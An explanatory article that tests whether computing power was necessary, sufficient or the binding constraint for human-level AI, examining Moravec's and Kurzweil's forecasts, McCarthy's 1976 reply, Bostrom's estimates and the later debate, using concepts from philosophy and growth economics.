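# Was computing power necessary, sufficient or the binding constraint for human-level AI? Testing the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

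## The claim that AI was waiting for faster computers

The hardware-bottleneck thesis is the view that a shortage of computing power held back artificial intelligence, and that AI would progress as computing power grew. Its best-known advocates are Hans Moravec, who began arguing for it in the 1970s, and Ray Kurzweil, who made a similar case to a much wider public from the late 1990s. Both estimated how much computing the human brain does, plotted how fast computers were getting cheaper, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive in the early decades of the twenty-first century. Human-level AI means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people.

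Moravec is a roboticist who earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1980 for work on a camera-equipped robot that took about five hours to cross an obstacle course. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography*, he then led the university's Mobile Robot Lab and wrote two books on the future of robot intelligence, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998).

Kurzweil is an inventor whose company in 1976 produced the first machine that could read printed documents aloud (Lemelson-MIT, *Raymond Kurzweil*). His books, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), made him the most widely read forecaster of human-level AI.

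### The thesis in general terms

Moravec came to believe that AI was waiting for faster computers after trying, in the early 1970s, to make a computer see in stereo. The Stanford mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. He reasoned that if computers couldn't match one basic function of the nervous system, they were much further from matching the whole. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that most people disagreed at the time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were good enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins to supply the theory it lacked.

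Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) compares AI to aviation. Flying with a weak engine is miserably difficult, he wrote, whereas "With enough power anything will fly." He thought most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, but the machines were too slow to run them, so researchers spent their time looking for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. On faster machines they could try rival schemes, see which worked, and improve from there. In aviation, too, refined aerodynamics came after people had some experience of flying bad aeroplanes. On this view, researchers still need good ideas, but computing power helps them find those ideas faster.

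McCarthy (1976) disagreed within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. These objections are independent, because someone could believe that human-level AI needed faster computers than those of 1976 and still agree with McCarthy that speed would not be enough without better ideas.

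Kurzweil argued in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* that evolutionary processes, among which he included technology, speed up over time. He called this the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil considered it only the latest stage of a longer exponential trend in computing, and in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) he counted four earlier technologies that had each sustained that trend for a while. An end to the shrinking of transistors would therefore not refute him if another technology continued the trend.

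### Units and basic concepts

Researchers now use "compute" as a noun for computing power, and they measure it in several ways.

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories in the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS. In 1976 Moravec calculated that passing one simple filter over a picture of 256 by 256 points took at least ten seconds, or roughly ten million instructions.

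*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) opens with the claim that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which AI researchers get faster machines. One of its examples is programs that read printed text. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 million instructions per second (MIPS), and they relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

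Other writers use operations per second, and 1 MIPS is a million (10^6) of these. Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, is therefore 10^14 operations per second. Some published MIPS figures, though, are only equivalents. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec multiplied the two numbers and rated Deep Blue as equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That rating applied only to chess, and the machine had about a thousand MIPS for any other task.

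The unit for modern AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.1 × 2.7. Engineers mostly use it to count total operations rather than to measure speed. A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second, for example, performs about 8.6 × 10^18 in a day. Any comparison between the MIPS of 1998 and today's FLOP is also rough, because many instructions do no arithmetic and one instruction on a current chip can carry out many multiplications.

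The difference between a speed and a total matters because an AI system that learns needs compute twice. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system, and running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate it. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with some extra signal-processing circuitry, but its word detectors had first been trained on hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers. Moravec expected robots to be developed the same way. Factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training, and every robot would receive a copy of the result.

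Training a system can take far more compute than running it. If a system takes 10^24 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run, a single computer just fast enough to run it would need more than 300 years to train it. An estimate of the brain's speed is an estimate of running compute, and it doesn't include the compute needed to find a program that uses that speed well.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Kurzweil's favourite example was the IBM 7094 that he shared with everyone else as a student at MIT. He told the Computer History Museum that a mobile phone of 2009 was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar. But better price-performance does not guarantee that anyone has a faster computer. According to Moravec, AI groups paid $100,000 for machines of about 1 MIPS in the early 1980s and $10,000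 in the middle of the decade, and by 1990 the same speed cost $1,000. A dollar then bought a hundred times as much computing, but a researcher who used the whole gain to spend less had no more computing power than before.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets people get the same result with less compute. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that starts at the top may have to check every entry. A program that opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats the step needs about twenty checks. Programming the same method more carefully can also save a lot of compute. Moravec noted in 1976 that his vision routines, hand-written in machine code, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers if he ran them in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language. However, the Lisp version took far less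 of a programmer's time to write. Compute and human effort can therefore partly replace each other, and the amount of compute a task needs depends on the method used.

### Hardware and software on separate schedules

While Moravec's estimates were still new, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when machines might surpass the best human minds in practically every field. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) explicitly treats hardware and software as separate problems and gives a date for each.

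He used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The low one was Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. The high one was about 10^17, which he got by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, the best supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for machines of their own. For software, he offered what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists might need about fifteen years, until 2012 or so, to learn enough about the brain's structure and learning rules for programmers to imitate them.

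Bostrom agreed with Moravec about the past, writing that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s because its computers had about the power of an insect's nervous system. But he did not assume that the software would arrive with the hardware. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, beyond Moravec's figure for the brain, and that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. One supercomputer that nobody had devoted to AI is weak evidence about what such a machine could have done, but it does show that hardware can reach the forecast level before the software exists.

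Bostrom was less accurate about methods. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The usual learning method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and corrects it accordingly. Bostrom thought that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand units and scaled badly beyond that.

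### What happened, and why people still argue about it

After 2012 neural networks became the leading approach to AI, first in recognising images and speech and later in handling language. Developers trained them by backpropagation, at sizes far beyond a few thousand units, using rapidly growing amounts of compute. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT came from this approach. Many specialists saw their own work overtaken. In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie (2025) described spending months at Oxford on ingenious computer vision designs, which a simple system trained with vastly more compute beat in early 2021.

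These events have made Moravec look like a prophet, and Albanie, who now works on testing AI models, has done much to spread his reputation. In a letter published on 30 December 2025, Albanie gives the name "Compute Theory of Everything" to the view he finds in Moravec's papers of 1976 and 1998. The letter makes three different claims. The first is about what AI required: the 1-MIPS machines of the early decades were not powerful enough. The second, repeated from Moravec, is about what held the field up: the lack of power distorted research and slowed it. The third is a prediction about what more compute will bring: given the much larger computers due in the next few years, AI is not approaching a plateau if Moravec is right. The defeat of Albanie's own designs in 2021 is good evidence that extra compute helped more than extra ingenuity in one field at one time, but it is much weaker evidence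 for the prediction.

Readers have drawn different conclusions from the letter. New Savanna's reply, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), agrees that AI needs enough compute but denies that compute is sufficient, arguing that large language models are a limited design and that more computing will not fix all their problems. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, an investment writer goes from the letter to Moravec's 1998 paper and becomes less sure of his disbelief in human-level AI. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) assumes that Moravec was right and asks why he stayed silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication".

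Moravec, now 77, gave an interview in 2026. According to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, he judged AI to be broadly on the course he had predicted but admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs, with people writing the code for each ability. He had not foreseen that neural networks would learn their abilities from data, or that they would so soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be taken for a human in conversation.

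Kurzweil's argument is no more settled. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, remarking that the book had anticipated nearly all the claims now being made. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) treats Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's case and compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

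Much of this praise and doubt is hard to assess because "Moravec was right" and "Kurzweil was wrong" can each refer to any of three claims. The necessity claim is that nobody could have built human-level AI without a certain large amount of compute. The sufficiency claim is that human-level AI would follow once that compute existed. The binding-constraint claim is that at each stage a little more compute would have advanced AI more than a little more of anything else.

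## Stating the three claims so that each can be proved wrong

The three claims can be tested only if they include numbers. "AI needed much faster computers" is too vague to test because it fits almost any history of the field. A testable version is "Nobody could have built human-level AI on less than 10^14 operations per second", because a single human-level program running on a slower machine would disprove it. That figure is Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain, used here as an example of a threshold whether or not it is the right one.

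Numbers alone aren't enough, though. "Necessary" and "sufficient" each cover two quite different ideas, and people often use "binding" as if it meant "necessary".

### Necessity

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if someone has opened a locked front door, they must have used the key. The example explicitly assumes that the person gets in the normal way, without violence, because someone could also break the lock. A claim of necessity is therefore incomplete until it is clear which alternatives count.

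Strict necessity is the claim that no possible program, including those nobody has thought of, could reach human level on less than a stated amount of compute. Historical necessity is the claim that researchers could not in practice have found a human-level program without that compute.

If someone in 2040 runs a human-level program on a machine that does 10^13 operations per second, strict necessity at 10^14 is false. Historical necessity could still be true, because the programmer may have learned how to write the program from decades of other people's experiments on much larger machines. To refute historical necessity, someone would have to find such a program without the benefit of the larger machines, or show that people could have done so earlier. Historians can't rerun the past, but they can take a method that worked and ask whether researchers twenty years earlier had the ideas to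 invent it and enough compute to notice that it was working.

Strict necessity is easy to refute but almost impossible to confirm, because it is a claim about all programs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can conclusively verify. Likewise, fifty years of failed programs can't show that every other program would have failed too. A mathematical proof of a minimum computing requirement would confirm the claim, but nobody has defined human intellectual work precisely enough to construct one.

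Social scientists look for necessary conditions by plotting the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. They then check whether the upper-left corner is empty, because good results without the condition would appear there (Greco, Guilera and colleagues, 2022, *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis as a Complement*). In one study cited in that paper, students had to attend at least half their classes to reach a grade of 90%, but some students with almost perfect attendance scored below 70%.

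If compute is necessary, then on the same graph for AI, with compute along the bottom and performance up the side, no system should appear in the upper-left corner. Greco and colleagues warn that two unrelated variables can also produce an empty corner, so finding one is only modest evidence of necessity. In AI, the corner may also be empty because few people tried hard to get high performance out of small machines.

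### Sufficiency

A condition is sufficient if the result always follows from it. Compute alone is never sufficient in this sense, because a computer does nothing without a program. The claim must therefore be that compute is enough given the software that people already have or will soon write. Its two versions differ in how much time they allow for writing that software.

Immediate sufficiency means that human-level AI follows as soon as the compute for it exists. According to AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), if progress in hardware matters much more than progress in software, human-level hardware and human-level AI should arrive at about the same time, a prediction that anyone can check.

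Delayed sufficiency allows a stated period for ordinary research effort. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg (2010) describes what he calls the hardware argument, in which processors as powerful as the brain become cheap by, for example, 2040 and lead to human-level AI within 30 years. He notes that critics usually attack the step from hardware to AI, because having wonderful hardware doesn't tell anyone how to run an AI on it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives the same argument with a delay of 20 years.

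Both versions can be proved wrong because both have a deadline. But Shulman and Sandberg's premise is that the software would "probably" arrive in time, so a missed deadline would count heavily against it without disproving it. And if human-level AI arrived on time only because governments had spent a tenth of national income on software research, that would not show that compute plus ordinary effort was enough.

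Compute could be sufficient in this sense without being necessary. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defined a cause as at least an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, 10^14 operations per second and twenty years of research might together reliably produce human-level AI, while the research without that compute might fail. A tenth of the compute and one brilliant idea might also have worked.

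### The binding constraint

Necessity and sufficiency are about reaching a threshold. The binding-constraint claim is that, at a particular time, a little more compute would have advanced the field more than a little more of any other input to AI research.

The economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) developed this idea in *Growth Diagnostics* for governments of poorer countries, which have many problems and can't fix them all at once. They recommend working on the obstacle whose slight reduction would raise welfare the most.

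Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why a scarce resource is not always the binding constraint. In the 1990s both countries saved little and had poorly educated workforces. If a lack of savings holds an economy back, its businesses and government should have to pay high interest rates to borrow. Brazil's did, with an overnight rate of over 30% after inflation in 1998. El Salvador's interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadoran emigrants sent more money home, total investment didn't rise. Educated workers also earned an unusually large premium in Brazil and a below-average one in El Salvador. A lack of projects worth investing in, rather than of savings or schooling, was holding back El Salvador's growth.

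The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic's economy grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed the weakness of the country's institutions. That weakness had mattered much less when the economy was smaller. A claim that compute was the binding constraint on AI therefore needs a date, and a claim that it was binding at every stage is a series of claims, one for each stage, any of which could be false.

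Economists have a checklist for finding binding constraints. Santos and Hani apply it to education in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, and it carries over to computing fairly easily. If compute is the binding constraint, laboratories should be willing to pay a lot for it, and their results should improve soon after they get more. Researchers should also be working hard to get round the shortage, perhaps by building special chips or writing programs in machine code. And methods that need little compute should be doing better than methods that need a lot.

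None of these signs settles the question alone, because a field can be short of two things at once. Santos and Hani stress that a factor is binding only if it is scarcer than the factors it is used with. If laboratories are bidding for computers, an investigator has to check whether they are bidding even harder for researchers.

The comparison also has to include inputs that money can't buy. Sandberg suggests that AI may depend on rare insights, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. Compute could then be the most useful thing a laboratory can buy without being what held the field back most.

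### Working the binding constraint with numbers

Whether a scarce input is binding depends on how the inputs combine. Let C be compute and S be software, meaning the ideas and research effort that go into programs, each scored on an invented scale. Suppose compute is scarce (C = 1) and software is plentiful (S = 10). The table gives four possible rules for combining them into output, here the pace of AI progress. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, from 0 (not at all) upwards.

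| Rule for output | Elasticity | Output at C = 1, S = 10 | Gain from doubling C | Gain from doubling S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(C, S) | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/S) | 0.5 | 1.82 | 83% | 5% |
| √(C × S) | 1 | 3.16 | 41% | 41% |
| (0.5√C + 0.5√S)² | 2 | 4.33 | 21% | 73% |

The rule min(C, S) means that output equals the smaller of the two inputs. Similarly, one left shoe and ten right shoes make one pair, and only another left shoe would make a second pair. Here compute is binding in the fullest sense until C reaches 10. Beyond that point, extra compute does not raise output and software is binding.

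With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, software can substitute for compute only slightly. Even unlimited software would raise output only from 1.82 to 2. That ceiling rises very quickly as the elasticity approaches 1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compute and research labour start equal, then compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. Progress can become at most 2 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, 32 times with about 0.83, and about 1,000 times with about 0.91. At 1 and above there is no ceiling.

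Under the square-root rule, doubling either compute or software raises output by 41%, even if software is a million times as plentiful as compute. Compute can therefore be very scarce without being any more binding than software, so its scarcity alone would not show that it is the binding constraint.

When the inputs replace each other easily, as in the last row, doubling the plentiful one helps more, because it already accounts for most of the output. But the scarce one helps more if "a little more" means one extra unit instead of an equal percentage. Raising C from 1 to 2 still adds 21%, whereas raising S from 10 to 11 adds only about 8%. Since nobody sells software by the unit, it is usually fairest to compare amounts of compute and research effort that cost the same.

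Biochemists have had the same trouble with chains of chemical reactions. *The return of metabolism* criticises textbooks for calling three different enzymes "rate-limiting" in the chain that breaks down sugar in cells. *Beyond Correlation* describes the remedy, which is to measure the percentage change in the whole flow for a small percentage change in each enzyme. These control coefficients add up to one, so they show how the enzymes share control. The same calculation gives compute a coefficient of 1 in the top row of the table, then 0.91, 0.5 and 0.24 in the rows below, with software making up the remainder. "Binding" then becomes a matter of degree, and two people who disagree about it may differ only on whether compute's share is 0.9 or 0.6.

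We don't yet know which row describes real AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the model to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers.

### How the claims fit together

*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) sets out four possibilities: a condition can be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. Adding "binding" makes eight combinations, seven of which have everyday examples.

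| Everyday case | Necessary? | Sufficient at once? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, for someone holding $1.99 at a turnstile that opens for $2 and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No such case exists just below the threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flour, for a baker with yeast, a hot oven and a nearly empty flour bin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flour, for a baker with a full flour bin and a broken oven | Yes | No | No |
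| Taxi money, for a traveller ten miles from home with $19 of the $20 fare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taxi money, for a traveller two minutes' walk from home with $5 of the $20 fare | No | Yes | No |
| Fertiliser, for tomatoes in poor soil with plenty of sun and water | No | No | Yes |
| A faster typewriter, for a novelist who has no plot | No | No | No |

McCarthy's 1976 reply to Moravec belongs in the last row, because he thought the field lacked ideas rather than speed. New Savanna's reply to Albanie, that compute is necessary but not sufficient, fits either of the rows about flour.

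The empty row reflects the one logical link between the claims. If a compute threshold is both necessary and immediately sufficient, compute must be the binding constraint just below it. Researchers slightly short of the threshold can't reach human level with more software, because the threshold is necessary. A little more compute would get them there at once, because the threshold is sufficient.

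The link holds only when computing power is already close to the threshold. Someone with 50 cents at the turnstile gains nothing from one more cent. Likewise, the link doesn't establish what held AI back in 1976, when its computers were about a hundred million times slower than Moravec's threshold. It also holds only if human-level AI follows without delay once the threshold is reached. If reaching the threshold only begins twenty years of research, hiring better researchers beforehand might speed up human-level AI more than a slightly faster computer would. The converse is false, since the tomatoes show that an input can be binding while being neither necessary nor sufficient.

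### What would count for and against each claim

Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, advises economists to work out what the evidence would have to look like if a particular model applied. Doing the same for each claim about AI before looking at the history makes it harder to treat every event as confirming the claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
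|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity of a stated amount | A proof that no program can manage with less; serious failed attempts give weaker support | One human-level program that needs less |
| Historical necessity of a stated amount | People had the key ideas early, tried them properly on smaller machines, and succeeded only with more compute | Researchers find a human-level program without that compute, or clearly could have |
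| Immediate sufficiency | Human-level AI appears as soon as the compute does, using software that already existed | People have the compute, use it for AI, and fall short |
| Delayed sufficiency within a stated time | Ordinary research produces human-level AI before the deadline | The deadline passes without human-level AI |
| Binding constraint in a stated period | Groups that got a little more compute advanced further than similar groups that spent the same on people or data | Extra compute brought little, while extra people, data or ideas brought more |

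The entries for binding constraints require comparisons between groups, and clean ones are rare in the historical record. Sandberg offers another test that can be run once human-level AI arrives. If hardware was the limit, the first such system should need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. If software was the limit, computers will have passed the required level years earlier, and its makers will be able to run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang.

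### Choices that can reverse a verdict

Two people can agree on every fact in the history of AI and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose to measure different things.

The verdicts depend partly on what "human-level" means. Moravec's chess rating for Deep Blue works out to about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, about a thirtieth of the 10^14 required under the strict necessity claim. Deep Blue therefore refuted that claim if championship chess counts as human-level AI, but not if the standard is the full range of human intellectual work. A narrower standard makes necessity easier to refute and sufficiency easier to confirm, so a judge who changes the standard between the two claims can reach any pair of verdicts.

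The judge must also decide whether the threshold applies to running compute or to training compute. If the threshold is a speed for running a finished system, Blue Gene/L, which had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by 2005, is a point against immediate sufficiency. If the system must first learn, and the learning takes 10^24 operations, a machine of that speed would have needed about 120 years to train it, so in 2005 nobody had the required compute and the claim was still untested. Researchers also use compute to try out ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that "compute" usually means training compute but sometimes means this experimental compute. Historical necessity depends heavily on experimental compute, because researchers have to find a method before they can train anything with it.

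The deadline for human-level AI also depends on whose computer counts. Bostrom thought AI researchers might get machines of a given speed up to ten years after the best supercomputers reached it. If we allow a delay of twenty years, the deadline is 2025 counting from Blue Gene/L, but could be 2035 counting from researchers' own machines, so human-level AI in 2030 would miss the first deadline and meet the second. AI Impacts uses cost instead. It counts hardware as human-level only when it matches the brain's computation for no more than the brain costs to run, which it estimates from human pay of about $100 an hour.

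The length of the delay matters just as much. Counting from 2005, the two decades in Shulman and Sandberg's paper ended in 2025, but the 30 years in Sandberg's own post last until 2035. If no system in 2025 could do the full range of human intellectual work, the two-decade version is wrong, but the 30-year version could still be right.

To make delayed sufficiency testable, a forecaster has to commit to one estimate of the brain's computing power as well as to a delay, because that estimate determines when the delay starts. AI Impacts' simplest calculation, made in 2017, put the arrival of human-level hardware anywhere from 2003 to 2058. With a delay of 20 to 30 years, the deadline could fall anywhere from 2023 to 2088.

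### Three common errors

Compute could have been necessary for human-level AI without being the binding constraint. People often infer the second from the first, and the usual vocabulary makes the mistake easier. *Understanding the success factors of MOOCs' retention intention*, a study of online courses, adopts a definition by Dul and colleagues of a necessary cause as "a constraint, a barrier, an obstacle, a bottleneck". But a baker with a broken oven needs flour to make bread, and more flour won't help until the oven is fixed. Similarly, showing that a 1-MIPS computer could never have run human-level AI would not show that AI researchers of the time would have got further with a 2-MIPS computer than with better ideas.

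AI systems tend to get better as they use more compute, but this correlation doesn't show that compute is sufficient for human-level AI. It describes the average over the range observed so far, and the trend may not continue beyond that range. Children get taller as they get older, for example, but they stop growing by adulthood. The systems that used more compute were also mostly newer, with better methods and more data, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the improvement came from compute.

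The cause may even run the other way. Investors may buy large computers for AI projects that already look likely to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of an imaginary academic, Lambert, whose presence always goes with a good seminar, perhaps because he talks well or perhaps because he picks seminars that would be good anyway. To test whether compute causes success, one needs cases in which somebody added compute for a reason unrelated to the project's prospects, or added it and changed nothing else.

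The remaining error is to state delayed sufficiency without a deadline. "Once the compute exists, human-level AI will follow eventually" has the same form as "unicorns exist", the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a statement that nobody can definitively show to be false. However many years pass without human-level AI, it might still come later, and if it comes even two hundred years later, the claim's supporters can say they were right. If they extend a deadline each time it passes, the claim again can't be proved wrong.

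## What Moravec claimed, from 1976 to 2004

For almost thirty years, Moravec consistently claimed that a shortage of computing power was slowing AI down. He was less consistent about whether enough computing power was necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. In 1976 he came close to writing that it would be sufficient, but by 1998 he had conceded that it would not be, at least not immediately. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice and changed his date for human-level AI several times, so criticism or praise of one text may not apply to another.

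### The million-fold gap

In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated in two ways that the human nervous system had about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10.

Moravec based one estimate on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million points, and the eye handles about ten pictures a second. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges. He therefore estimated that human vision performs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 simple operations on a million-point picture every second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so by this estimate human vision was at least 1.6 million times as fast. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

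The other method compared how fast the brain and the computer could change state. Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can switch a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar count, the PDP-10's rate was at most about 10 million bits per second, so the ratio is 4 million, which he rounded down. The two results agree less closely than they seem to, because the first covers only vision and this one covers the whole nervous system.

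Moravec allowed that some machines might need less computing power than the gap implied. He pointed out that engineers would need far fewer PDP-10s if they took them apart and rewired the components for the job. Two years later, in a version for a science fiction magazine, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he added that a single PDP-10 might be enough for vision, though someone would have to design new wiring for each task. He also supposed that physics allows something that works like a human being but is vastly smaller and more efficient, and that evolution had not had time to find it. These views are consistent with historical necessity but not with strict necessity.

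He was blunter about the binding constraint. In 1976 he wrote that "the enormous shortage of ability to compute is distorting our work," and he complained that leading AI researchers wanted to find the laws of intelligence before building anything. He wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction.

The 1978 version gives an example from his own research. His program used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles, and took several minutes to process each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures before he could see whether a change had helped, so a test took hours. If an idea slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, the test would take days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try it. Some of these ideas, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, needed very little extra programming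 and would almost certainly have improved the results.

That is good evidence that a faster computer would have helped one project, but weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Vision needs unusually large amounts of computing, and Moravec did not compare the benefit of a faster computer with that of a better idea.

Moravec came closest to claiming that computing power was sufficient in one remark, that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". If that was true, most of the software already existed and only the machines were missing. He was more cautious in the rest of the essay. In his flight analogy, power comes first, since with enough of it even a shingle will fly, but a good aeroplane also needs later refinement.

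Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years. In 1976 a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. By 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million of these machines, "putting human equivalence within reach". By the prices he gave in 1998, a million dollars in the mid-1980s bought about a hundred workstations of 1 MIPS each. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because complete workstations cost more than processors bought in bulk, but his forecast was still too optimistic by a very large factor.

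### McCarthy's reply

In his roughly page-long *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy denied that more computing power was either strictly necessary or sufficient. He wrote that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough, though Moravec had not really claimed strict necessity. He also doubted that a billion-fold increase in power would be enough with the ideas of the time. The two remarks are consistent because they answer different claims.

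He also allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec was asking for. He therefore partly agreed with Moravec about how researchers would get there. Even if a program for a small machine existed, they might find it sooner by working on a big one.

They did disagree about brute force. McCarthy called the sentence about known solutions "simply false", and he saw a way to test it without a faster computer, since a slow machine can do the same work given more time. By Moravec's figures, a thousand operations on a million-point picture would take 160 seconds each, or about two days in total. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours. If Moravec knew how to make a computer see by brute force, he should have been able to demonstrate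 it on one picture.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the solutions were known, but a much weaker one to the claim that researchers needed speed to find them. Nobody gets a vision program right at the first attempt, and at nine hours a picture, a test on thirty pictures takes more than eleven days. Moravec's complaint about his own slow experiments fits the second claim, but it also implies that he was still looking for the solution. He nevertheless repeated the sentence about brute force word for word in 1978.

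### Did *Mind Children* predict AI for 2010 or for 2028?

By the time he wrote *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had a new way of estimating the brain's computing power. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. A computer would need about a billion operations per second to detect the edges and movements that the retina detects. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates that with a Cray 2, one of the most powerful supercomputers of the time. He then scaled the retina figure up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second for the whole brain.

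The book predicts hardware of that power before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. The twenty-year gap is due entirely to the difference in price. In 1976 Moravec had found that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold fall takes twenty years. McCarthy, who read the manuscript in 1986, wrote in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* that many of the proposals for extremely small computers involved wishful thinking.

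People still disagree about which of the two dates was Moravec's forecast for human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary conversation set in 1988, in which a character called Moravec predicts "strong AI", meaning human-level AI, for about 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this example to argue that nobody can predict when AI will arrive from the computing power of the brain. Several readers replied that he had the date wrong, because the relevant section of Moravec's book is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028.

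Yudkowsky's reading has some support. If AI lacks only computing power, human-level AI should appear on the first machine that has enough, and Moravec himself forecast that such a machine would exist by 2010. In the 1970s, Moravec had also tied his dates to huge, expensive machines.

By 1988, though, he had stopped doing so. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he recalled that his first article had "implausibly" called for someone to spend billions of dollars on hardware for what might be a single humanlike machine. Later versions promised human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. Then he noticed that the individual computers in AI laboratories were getting weaker, as mainframes shared by whole institutions gave way to minicomputers shared by small groups, and then to personal workstations. In *Mind Children*, he therefore "rescheduled" humanlike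 performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. His 2004 retrospect agrees that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him, so although he expected the machine of 2010 to exist, he did not expect anyone to use it for AI.

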